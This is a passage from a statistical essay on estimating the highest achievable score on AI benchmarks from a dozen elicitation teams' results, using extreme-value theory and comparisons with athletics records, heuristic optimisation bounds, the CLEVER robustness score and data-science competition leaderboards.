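Suppose the 200-question benchmark had the same share of faulty questions. Its ceiling would also be 83.6, close to the 83.4 endpoint of the moment fit to the twelve scores. The fit would look very accurate, but the limit would come from the answer key, and a far better model would run into it too. The best team, which scored 78 percent, would already have answered 156 of about 167 valid questions, or 93 percent. We can't tell from the twelve scores whether this is the case or whether every question is sound and the model itself can't get past 83.

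The ceiling of 83.6 is not a firm limit either, because it depends partly on what the model saw in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. A model trained on enough information of this kind could score at least 89.8 percent if it also solved all the sound problems.

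One cannot find the ceiling on scores by simply subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated review with human supervision judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. Subtracting these shares would give ceilings of 72.6 and 65.9 percent, but the best model had already scored 80.3 percent.

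Part of the explanation is that some errors help the model. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. Even without subtracting those tasks, the estimated ceiling would be only 75.3 percent, so models must also pass some tasks whose tests are too strict or whose descriptions are incomplete. An audit meant to establish a ceiling has to identify the questions that a correct answer cannot pass, which are only some of the broken ones.

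Teams also have to use the same questions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark as flawed and uses only the 484 of its 500 problems that Epoch could validate on its own systems. If the 16 omitted problems differ in difficulty from the rest, pooling scores from the 484-problem and 500-problem versions adds differences unrelated to elicitation.

### Two ways to respect the cap

When scores approach 100, an analyst has to stop the model from predicting impossible values. One way is the logit transformation, which replaces a score s with

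log[s / (100 − s)].

One way to keep forecasts at or below 100 is to transform each score x with the logit, ln(x/(100 − x)), which turns 50 into 0, 78 into 1.27, and 100 into infinity. The analyst fits a distribution without an upper limit to the transformed scores and converts the results back. No forecast can then exceed 100, but this method assumes that the endpoint is exactly 100. The other way is to fit a GPD and require its endpoint to be at or below 100. With a threshold of 64, σ/|ξ| may then not exceed 36.

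The table shows the results of both approaches for the twelve scores. The first row is based on all twelve, and the other rows are based on the six above 64. The forecasts are return levels.

| Model | ξ | 100 further attempts | 1,000 | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution after the logit | 0 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 100 |
| Exponential tail after the logit | −0.31 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 100 |
| GPD with its endpoint fixed at 100 | −0.21 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 100 |
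| GPD with its endpoint at or below 100, method of moments | −0.52 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.4 |

The first two rows share a transformation and an endpoint, but their forecasts for 1,000 attempts differ by more than eight points. The normal version's forecast is closer to that of the last row, which ends at 83.4, than to those of the other models that end at 100. Under the normal version, only one attempt in a million would score above about 90, so an endpoint of 100 in such a model is a poor guide to which scores are achievable.

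The logit also magnifies the effect of luck near the cap. On a 200-question test, one more right answer raises the transformed score by 0.03 at 78 percent and by 0.29 at 98 percent. One lucky answer by a team near the cap can change the fitted tail considerably, and a perfect score makes the fit impossible without some adjustment.

If an audit has found a scoring ceiling below 100, the logit formula needs that ceiling in place of 100. The GPD needs less adjustment, because the analyst only has to lower the upper limit on its endpoint. The GPD is also safer when nobody has checked the answer key, because its endpoint can fall below that limit. But the data must then determine the endpoint, and twelve scores do this badly. The maximum product of spacings, for example, put the endpoint at about 102, so if the endpoint couldn't exceed the cap, the cap would largely determine the estimate. Priors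 cut off at 100 have the same weakness.

### The best score as a stand-in for the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues study saturation, which they define as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to its ceiling. Since the true ceiling is usually unknown, they use the best observed score instead of estimating the ceiling.

Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 if the five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

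The index therefore measures how closely the top scores cluster. It can't show whether they are near a limit, because it treats the best model's score as the ceiling, however low that score is. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that top models may cluster at a low score because they share a weakness that a new technique later removes. They call this stagnation and say it is often hard to distinguish from saturation, because reliable estimates of ceilings and noise are rare.

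In the standard error, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, so 200 questions count as about 14. For the twelve scores, the gap between 78 and 67 then gives an index of 0.65, or moderate saturation. Counting all 200 questions gives 0.002, which is very low. The study found that this choice hardly affects the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category.

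The best score can underestimate or overestimate the scoring ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score in the snapshot by Xu and colleagues is 79.2 percent, 4.4 points below the ceiling of 83.6 percent implied by OpenAI's audit. On SWE-bench Pro, weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, so the best score of 80.3 percent may be higher than an honest solver without inside knowledge could achieve.

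## Whether the scores come from one stable distribution

Even with a perfect answer key, an endpoint is meaningful only if the scores come from the same distribution. They may not, because elicitation teams differ in skill, borrow each other's tools and work at different times. Sprinters also differ in ability, yet statisticians have been estimating how fast the best of them could run 100 metres since at least 2006.

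### A separate limit for every sprinter

In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, John Einmahl and Yi He treat each athlete's times as independent draws from one distribution, which may differ between athletes. They assume that this distribution has an endpoint, the athlete's personal limit, and define the ultimate world record as the best of these limits.

They take each athlete's best time of a year, for up to five years per athlete, from World Athletics lists for 1991 to 2023. This gives 25,244 times from 5,618 men and 11,654 from 2,528 women. They convert the times to speeds, so that the limit is an upper endpoint, and apply the moment estimator to all the speeds together.

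Pooling such different athletes is legitimate because the estimators target the tail of the average distribution, as He explains in the abstract of a talk at SCMS, a mathematics centre in Shanghai. An average of many distributions ends where the last of them ends, so its endpoint is the best of the personal limits. Slow athletes contribute few results to the tail and do not lower the limit. The general theory appeared in He and Einmahl's *Extreme Value Statistics for General Heterogeneous Data through the Average Tail* (2026).

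The more usual approach treats all athletes' personal bests as draws from a single distribution. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether a GEV fits the personal bests in six men's indoor events and rejected it for all six. Differences between athletes may be only part of the reason, because ranking lists leave out slower athletes and a GEV doesn't account for that.

### What repeated results reveal

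With one result per athlete, nobody can tell whether a fast time came from a fast athlete or a good day. Einmahl and He therefore measure heterogeneity, the degree to which athletes' distributions differ, using only athletes with at least two results. In effect, they pick one of the 1,000 fastest times at random, pick another time by the same athlete, and check whether it is also among the 1,000 fastest. If all athletes had the same distribution, it would be in about 4 percent of cases for men and 9 percent for women. The actual figures are 63 percent for men and 64 percent for women.

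Heterogeneity makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 200 athletes have five results each, and every result has a 5 percent chance of exceeding some threshold. The number of results above the threshold then averages 50, with a variance of 47.5. If instead 20 of the athletes exceed the threshold half the time and the others never do, the average is still 50, but the variance is only 25, because luck no longer determines which athletes supply the fast times. The endpoint estimate gains less precision, because it also depends on how the fastest results are spread out. Einmahl and He estimate that allowing for heterogeneity reduces the variance by about 35 percent, which makes the standard error about a fifth smaller.

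This gain depends on treating the athletes as fixed. If each of the 200 athletes had a one in ten chance of being fast, the number of fast athletes would vary, and the variance would be 137.5, almost three times the original figure. Repeated results therefore help estimate the limit of the athletes in the sample more precisely, but they are a poor substitute for more athletes when estimating the limit of a wider population. The distinction may matter little for sprinting, because the lists include most of the world's best sprinters, but a dozen elicitation teams are only a small sample of those who might try.

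Using the fastest 5 percent of results, Einmahl and He estimate a shape of about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women. They repeat the calculation using between 3 and 7 percent of the results and report the median:

| | World record | Estimated limit | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

The women's bound is further from the record partly because there are fewer data. It is also more sensitive to the number of results used. With exactly 5 percent of the results, the bound is 10.11 seconds for women and 9.47 for men.

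### Why earlier estimates differed

*Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006; journal version 2008) and *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (Einmahl and Smeets, 2011) both used one personal best per athlete. Tilburg University gives the 2006 study's limits for the 100 metres, and Univers' *UvT-econometricians* (2012) reports a later update for men.

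| Estimate | Data | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | Personal bests of 970 men and 578 women | 9.29 s | 10.11 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets | Personal bests, January 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 s | 10.33 s |
| Update in Univers | Personal bests of 1,034 men, January 1991 to July 2012 | 9.36 s | – |
| Einmahl and He | Up to five annual bests per athlete, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |

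Using personal bests instead of annual bests should not by itself change the limit, because taking a maximum does not change the endpoint. But the period, the number of athletes and the choice of top results all changed between studies, so no single cause explains the differences. The later studies exclude times from before 1991, when doping controls were inadequate, according to Univers. The 2012 update includes Usain Bolt's 9.58, which he ran after the 2011 study's data ended.

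Small differences in the estimated shape can produce such changes. With a threshold near 10.1 seconds and a fixed scale, changing the shape from −0.20 to −0.18 would lower the men's limit by about 0.06 seconds. This is three times the 0.02-second gap between Bolt's record and the newest estimate of the limit.

The estimated limit also depends on the analyst's choices. Freakonometrics' *How Fast the Fastest Human Would Run 100m?* re-creates the 2011 analysis in code. The code sets the shape to −0.2 and averages only the endpoint estimates between 37.6 and 38 kilometres per hour, so the resulting limit had to fall between 9.47 and 9.57 seconds. The original study chose the number of top results by a formula that minimises the estimated error of the shape, which leaves less to judgement.

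### Teams with limits of their own

Each elicitation team also has its own limit, set by its skills, budget and habits. If the team that scored 78 made 50 more attempts, the results would show how much higher that team could score, but little about what a thirteenth team could achieve with the same model. The highest score the model can reach is the highest limit among all teams that might work on it, including those that have not yet tried.

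Estimating that maximum means first estimating each team's limit from its runs, then using those limits to estimate the limits of other teams. The second step still has only twelve data points, each itself an estimate. *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (2022) studies the related problem of inferring extreme values of individual characteristics from noisy estimates of them. Its results require the noisy estimates to have essentially the same tail as the true values, which is doubtful for team limits based on two or three runs each.

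Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, combines both levels in one Bayesian model of Olympic weightlifting. The model includes an unobserved maximum for each lifter on each competition day and links a lifter's days through a lifter-specific effect. It uses 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes, averaging four competitions each. For men weighing 110 kilograms, the estimated ceilings are 1 to 3 percent above the heaviest lifts since 2019. Fitting the distribution to the best lifts alone raises the ceilings by 6 and 12 kilograms in the two disciplines, because the best lift of a day that ends on a success tends to overstate what the athlete can do.

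A benchmark on which teams publish only their best runs could create the same bias. Leonelli had to use outside measurements to estimate the amount of luck in a lift, because the competition data could not determine it. Elicitation teams could measure the luck in their scores by running the same system several times. But those reruns would not count as separate attempts for Einmahl and He's method, because they show the luck in one system's scores rather than the range of systems a team can build.

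To use that method, an organiser would need at least two independent attempts from most teams, on the same model and the same questions. A team's second attempt usually starts from the code of its first, which violates the assumption of independent draws. To make the attempts more independent, a large company could split its engineers into groups that don't communicate, and a team that relies on automatic prompt optimisation could rerun the optimiser from different starting points. The organiser would also have to record every attempt and which team made it.

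Twelve teams with two attempts each would still be too few. If the teams were all alike and one of a team's attempts was among the six best of the 24 scores, the other would be there too 5 times in 23, or 22 percent of the time. Two teams with both attempts in the top six would suggest real differences, but this would happen about 9 percent of the time even if the teams were all alike. The top 5 percent of 24 scores is also just one score. Getting 20 scores into the top 5 percent would take 400 scores, or 200 teams with two attempts each.

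### Shared tools and prompts

Teams often start from the same public agent framework or copy a prompt that worked for someone else. Suppose that, because of this copying, the best of twelve scores behaves like the best of four independent ones. Its distribution function is then F(x)⁴ instead of F(x)¹². Both reach 1 at the same point, so the endpoint doesn't change, but the best score tends to be further below it. A score that one attempt in twenty would beat goes unbeaten 81 percent of the time with four independent teams, compared with 54 percent with twelve. An analyst who treats all twelve teams as independent will therefore take the lack of scores above 78 as stronger evidence of an endpoint near 78 than it is.

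The effect on confidence bounds is larger. With a known shape of −1, the five scores above 65.5 gave a 95 percent upper bound of 88.3. If two of the five teams had copied others, the five scores would count as only three independent ones, and the same formula would give 99.4. With only two independent scores, the bound would be above the cap.

Correcting for this requires knowing who copied whom, which cannot be determined from the scores. An organiser could compare the teams' code, as Patel and colleagues did for the maintenance contest, and count groups of similar systems instead of teams. This would widen the interval, but it would not correct the estimate if a shared tool limited the scores, as the software did for Palisade's three agents. Adding more teams with the same tool would only make the estimate of the wrong limit more precise.

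Existing theory covers parts of this problem. Einmahl and He allow for negative shape parameters but assume that different athletes' results are independent. Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler, in *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, allow for strong heterogeneity and dependence over time, but their theory is for heavy-tailed distributions, which have no endpoint.

### New techniques

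Einmahl and Magnus say that their limits describe what was possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug laws that existed when they wrote. Such a limit can be correct when published but too low a year later, and this is a particular risk for AI benchmarks because elicitation methods can improve a lot in a year.

In the simplest case, a new technique cuts every team's errors by the same proportion. If a tool removed a fifth of each team's errors, the best score would rise from 78 to 82.4 and the endpoint of the moment fit from 83.4 to 86.7, while the shape would stay the same. An organiser could test this by rerunning several earlier systems with the tool added. If they all lost about a fifth of their errors, the old scores could be converted and still used. If one system gained two points and another gained twenty, the shape would probably have changed too, and the old fit would be a poor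 guide to the new limit.

Partial adoption is harder to notice. If three of the twelve teams already had the tool, the endpoint of the average distribution would be the higher limit, the one with the tool. But only those three teams could score above the old limit, so the estimate would depend on three scores even though the analyst would report a sample of twelve.

Statisticians who estimate sporting limits handle such changes differently. Leonelli excludes weightlifting results from before March 2017, although the archive goes back to 1998. The sport later abolished its old weight categories, and retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics led to 61 doping violations, 34 of them by medallists. No woman weighing about 86 kilograms has since come close to the heaviest lifts of 2009 and 2012, and a model that included those lifts would have treated them as still achievable. Leonelli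 includes a linear time trend for the remaining years.

*Determining the best track performances of all time* keeps the older results. It models improvement over time with an exponential trend, and uses a separate process for the changing ability of the athlete population. Performances from different eras can then be compared, and Lee Evans's 400-metre world record from 1968 ranks as the best men's performance. But the result depends on the assumed trend, as the result did in the analysis of the Chicago marathon.

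Einmahl and He object to a different use of trends, extrapolating the progression of world records. They argue that this method relies on few data and estimates what will be possible in the distant future instead of tomorrow. The biologist Mark Denny used this type of analysis, based on the best time of each year, to estimate a limit of 9.48 seconds for men, as described in The Roar's *Humans can't bolt much faster than Usain* (2016).

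Both questions matter for elicitation. A developer that will withdraw a model next month needs to know only the limit of today's methods, but one that publishes the weights also has to allow for later methods, about which today's scores contain no information. Forecasting a fixed number of further attempts avoids part of this difficulty if the attempts come before methods change much. Dated scores would show how quickly methods change. If later teams score no higher than earlier ones once the analyst adjusts for their effort and tools, pooling the scores is reasonable. If the average rises by several points every few months, the pooled endpoint describes a mixture of old and new methods, and it is better to fit the most recent scores separately, even though there are fewer of them.

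## How estimated limits have fared when tested

Dated scores can show whether elicitation methods are improving, but an estimated limit also has to be tested separately. A later score above the estimate proves it was too low, but if no score ever reaches the estimate, it could be exactly right or far too high. Testing the method on problems with a known best answer reveals errors in both directions.

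Few estimates have been tested this way, and only some of those rest on extreme-value theory. The bounds for optimisation problems and the CLEVER score for neural networks both use it. The estimates from data-science competitions, marathon records and speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) rely on other models of how results improve.

### Problems with a known best answer

Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through a set of towns. Checking every route would take too long, so it uses a heuristic, a method that usually finds a good route but cannot prove it is the shortest. Running the heuristic from many random starting points gives many route lengths, and the length of the shortest possible route is roughly the lower endpoint of their distribution. The twelve teams' situation is similar because each result comes from a search rather than a single random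 draw.

Golden and Alt (1979), in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems*, developed confidence intervals for such endpoints. The usual interval assumes that the results follow a Weibull distribution, which is a GEV with a negative shape (mirrored if low values are better). Whatever the shape, each result has a 37 percent chance (e^(−1)) of lying further from the endpoint than the distribution's scale, b. The chance that all n independent results lie that far away is e^(−n), so the best result is almost certainly within b of the endpoint.

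For the twelve scores, the standard quick estimate of the endpoint is

78 + (78 − 73.5)² / [(73.5 − 52) − (78 − 73.5)] = 79.2.

About 63 percent of results should lie within b of the endpoint. The eighth-best of the twelve scores is 62.5, so b is roughly 79.2 − 62.5 = 16.7, and the upper bound on the endpoint is 78 + 16.7 = 94.7. The nominal confidence is 1 − e^(−12), or 99.999 percent, which is implausibly high for twelve scores because the calculation treats b as known, when b is estimated from the same scores and depends on an uncertain estimate of the endpoint.

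If the best team were left out of the calculation, the estimate would be 73.9 and the bound 84.9, so the score of 78 would be above the estimate but below the bound. When the two best results are equal, the formula gives the tied score as the limit. In the industrial maintenance contest, that limit would have been 72.73.

*Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization* (Derigs, 1985) tested confidence intervals for the optimum on two notoriously difficult problems: the route problem, and the problem of assigning facilities to sites so that those with much traffic between them are close together. The intervals always contained the true optimum on published route problems, but the results on the assignment problems were somewhat less satisfactory.

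Carling and Meng (2015) ran a larger test in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, applying three heuristics to 40 problems with known optima. Each problem was to place a given number of facilities as close as possible to customers. The statistical bounds were reliable, provided that the heuristic's solutions were already close to the optimum. This condition makes the bounds less useful for elicitation, because an analyst who knew that the twelve scores were close to the highest achievable score would have little need for a bound.

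Cacciari's particle-physics study also includes some maximum-likelihood fits. For 13 and 14 particles, the reported endpoints are less than one standard error below values that the optimiser had already found. For nine particles, as for ten, one fit put the endpoint too high, 2.6 standard errors above a value that two optimisers had each reached more than ten times.

Treating the best result so far as the limit also failed in this problem. For every number of particles from 7 to 14, Cacciari's value was higher than that of an earlier numerical study, by up to about 1 percent. The earlier researchers had warned that their values might only be lower bounds.

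One can also check a sample's best result without fitting a tail. Weis, Maggio and colleagues (2026) did this for the settings of seven software systems in *Evaluating Risk and Confidence in Performance Bounds of Configuration Sampling Strategies*. They compared the best setting in a sample with a known reference and calculated the share of all settings that would beat the sample's best. The share depended on the sampling method. For the same number of measurements, the best results consistently came from identifying the influential options, fixing them and sampling again.

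Such a guarantee needs no reference when sampling is purely random. If more than 22 percent of possible attempts would beat 78, the chance that twelve random attempts would all fail to beat it is less than 5 percent. So an analyst can be 95 percent confident that at most 22 percent of further attempts would beat the best team. This bound requires no assumption about the tail, but it doesn't show how much higher those attempts would score.

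A similar experiment could test endpoint estimators on AI benchmarks. A laboratory could score one model with, say, 300 combinations of prompts and tools, repeatedly estimate the endpoint from twelve randomly chosen scores, and compare each estimate with the highest of the 300 scores.

### The CLEVER score

A prominent 2018 test of extreme-value theory in AI concerned a network's robustness rather than its best score. A small, deliberate change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that smaller changes are harmless.

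Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed using a network's slopes to estimate the smallest change to an image that would make the network mislabel it. Suppose the correct label leads the runner-up by 6 points, and no change to the image can reduce this lead by more than 2 points per unit of change. An attacker then needs a change of at least 3 units. The steepest slope near the image, 2 in this example, is hard to find. Their method, CLEVER, samples many nearby images in batches, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a Weibull distribution to these maxima. The endpoint of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the steepest slope.

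Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold. Some networks are almost flat around most images but change abruptly in very narrow regions. Random samples nearly always miss those regions, so the fitted endpoint is too low and the network appears safer than it is. In the example above, a narrow region with a slope of 20 would reduce the guaranteed safe distance from 3 units to 0.3, but the samples might miss it.

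Weng and colleagues replied with extensions that handle some of these cases, such as networks that apply abrupt transformations to their inputs. Researchers who need a guarantee now generally compute a provable bound from the network's weights, or add random noise to the inputs in a way that permits a proof. CLEVER still provides an estimate where such proofs are impractical.

The objection applies directly to elicitation, where a tool that few teams use corresponds to a narrow steep region. With little compute, CLEVER could at least draw thousands of samples from a distribution its designers had chosen. Elicitation teams can't do this, and they have no equivalent of a proof from the network's weights.

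### Ten data-science competitions

Competitions on a fixed dataset are closer to the twelve-team example. The company DrivenData runs such competitions and publishes a leaderboard while teams submit predictions over several weeks. In *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 1)*, Downey and Slavitt asked whether the early entries could be used to predict how good the predictions can eventually get. The scores are log losses, which penalise confident wrong predictions, so lower is better.

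Their simplest method is to combine the predictions of the best two or three models. If the combination clearly beats the best single model, there is still room for improvement. In a competition to tell honey bees from bumblebees, the best score improved from 0.4 to 0.12 within days and then stood for almost a month. Combining the top two models still gave a substantially better score at the end, which suggests that a longer competition would have brought further progress. In a competition to predict household poverty, combining models gave no visible advantage after day 30, and the scores hardly improved after that.

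This method would suit elicitation teams that share their answers. On the 200 questions, the top three teams scored 78, 73.5 and 71 percent. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right on about 83.5 percent of the questions, so a majority vote would score at least that much. Teams that use the same model probably share many errors, which would reduce the gain. But a combined system is itself a way of using the model, so its score would be an achieved result, unlike a fitted endpoint.

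Combining models gives a single number with no margin of error. For that reason, Downey and Slavitt, in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 2)*, also modelled how the record falls over time. They write each score as

score = limit + error,

where the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution. The scores then follow a three-parameter log-normal distribution. This is not an extreme-value model, because it describes all the errors and not only the smallest. They chose it because the scores in a practice competition were roughly log-normal.

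The choice also gives the tail a finite endpoint and a shape parameter of exactly zero, so entries very close to the limit are extremely rare. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, about one entry in 90 is closer to the limit than a tenth of the typical distance, and about one in half a million is closer than a hundredth. The best entries can therefore remain well short of the limit, and the estimated limit depends heavily on the log-normal assumption.

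Many competition entries are poor and contain little information about the limit, so Downey and Slavitt use an exact score only when it breaks the current record. For any other entry, the model uses only the fact that it was below the record at the time. The order of entry therefore matters. If the team with 78 percent had entered first, the other eleven scores would count only as "below 78".

They combine the two methods by using the result from the combined models to choose a prior for the limit, then updating it with the record progression to get a posterior. The twelve scores show why outside information might be necessary. In a log-normal model with an upper limit, scores bunch up near the limit and trail off below it. These scores are almost symmetric and skew very slightly the other way, so matching their skew would give no upper limit.

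Downey and Slavitt tested the combined method by using the first 28 days of each of ten competitions to predict the rest. The winning score fell within the 90 percent interval for the limit in eight competitions, and the progression of the record stayed within its 90 percent interval in seven.

The model did well in the poverty competition. The winning score was close to the median estimate of the limit, and the record fell at about the predicted rate. In the Hakuna Ma-data competition, the model predicted little room for improvement, but scores soon dropped below both intervals. Downey and Slavitt suggest that one reason for the failure was the relatively small number of entries in the first 28 days. An elicitation exercise with a dozen scores would have the same problem.

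They call these results promising but not a rigorous evaluation. If the 90 percent intervals were accurate, eight or fewer successes in ten would occur 26 percent of the time, and seven or fewer would occur 7 percent of the time. Ten competitions are therefore too few to distinguish a reliable method from a somewhat overconfident one. Also, if a competition ends long before teams exhaust the possibilities, the winning score should fall short of even a correctly estimated limit, perhaps by enough to lie outside the interval. The method did slightly worse at forecasting the record's progression, which is the cleaner test.

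### The fastest possible marathon

An economist's estimates of the fastest possible men's marathon show how much an estimated limit can move when new records arrive. Monash Lens' *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier* describes the model, which follows the world record over time and assumes improvements become harder to achieve. Extending the curve far into the future gives a limit. The approach comes from the economics of innovation and doesn't use extreme-value theory.

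| Estimate | World record | Estimated limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 3 min 34 s |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 4 min 55 s |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | 5 min 30 s |

Each time the record fell, the estimated limit fell by more, so the gap between them grew. Part of the change in 2023 came from using a different curve. The first limit was for a performance with a one in ten chance, while the second was based on a runner like Kelvin Kiptum, then the record holder, whose performances were closer to a one in four chance. The later revision, from 1:55:40 to 1:54:00, came after Sabastian Sawe set a record in London in April 2026.

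No runner has beaten any of the three limits, so none has been refuted. The model's dates have been tested more strictly. The original version predicted the first official time under two hours for around May 2032, and the 2023 version predicted it for March 2027. Sawe broke two hours six years before the first predicted date and eleven months before the second.

Using data up to 2023, the model put the chance of a time just under two hours on the day of Sawe's run at one in 4.29, and the chance of his actual time at one in 7.4. The short-term forecast held up reasonably well, but the new record moved the long-term limit by 100 seconds. The economist accepts that small changes in the curve today have large effects on a limit that may be hundreds of years away. Estimates of the fastest possible 100 metres, which unlike this model rest on extreme-value theory, have also shifted as data and methods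 changed.

### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

Speedrunning offers far more records than athletics. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 of them in 25 categories, each a particular game with particular rules. They found that the typical relative improvement shrinks as a power of the number of records so far. If R(t) is the t-th record in a category, their model is

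log log[R(t)/R(t+1)] = α + β log t + random error.

α and β may differ between categories, but the model estimates them together, so the estimates for a category with few records also draw on data from the others. For machine learning, they applied a similar model to logit-transformed error rates. Their data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They predicted the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks that had enough records.

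The comparison is with a forecast that the record will not change. The errors below are mean L2 errors, which give extra weight to large misses:

| Forecast | No change | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Next speedrunning record | 3.33% | 3.20% |
| Speedrunning record eight weeks later | 3.99% | 3.17% |
| Last machine-learning record | 24.0% | 16.9% |

The power law did better in every row, but only slightly better for the next speedrunning record, because every model failed to predict a few large improvements. A forecast of no change is also an easy baseline to beat when the next event is by definition an improvement. For machine learning, a model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3 percent, so the data are only weak evidence for one kind of slowdown over the other.

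The two versions can imply different limits even when their short-term forecasts are nearly equal. If improvements shrink exponentially, their total is finite and the records approach a limit. Under the power law, this happens only if β is below −1. If β is −1 or higher, speedrunning times would eventually approach zero, which is impossible for a real game.

The estimate of β for speedrunning depends on how many records the fit includes. With the first ten records in each category, the average β is −1.30, with a 95 percent interval from −1.51 to −1.08. By Erdil and Sevilla's formula, a typical category would level off at about 64 percent of its first record time. With the first 50 records, the average is −0.93, and the formula no longer gives a limit. Ten records per category were still enough to improve on the no-change forecast.

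For machine-learning benchmarks, β was −0.57. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their limits. They still expected most benchmarks to have a lowest possible error above zero, and improvements to slow down as models approached it. Their model doesn't include this slowdown, so it can't be used to predict when it will begin. Akhtar and colleagues later found saturation, but in a different collection of benchmarks.

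Erdil and Sevilla also tested the assumption behind most endpoint estimates, that attempts are independent draws from one distribution. If they are, records quickly become rare. When 10 percent of attempts would beat the current record, beating it takes ten attempts on average. Typically, only 5 percent of attempts would beat the new record, so beating that one takes about 20. In the long run, each wait is about e, or 2.7, times as long as the one before. But in both speedrunning and machine learning, the waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly.

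A rapidly growing number of attempts could explain this without any change in the distribution. Erdil and Sevilla reject that explanation as too flexible, because it can fit any series of records if both the distribution and the rate of attempts are chosen freely. They do find one link to extreme-value theory when β is exactly −1. In that case, the records behave like repeated draws whose logarithms follow a Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with a shape parameter of zero.

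The same reasoning gives a simple check on the twelve teams' scores if they are dated. Twelve independent draws from one distribution produce 3.1 records on average, counting the first score as a record. Six or more records would occur 3.4 percent of the time. If half of the teams had beaten everyone before them, the analyst should suspect that methods were improving.
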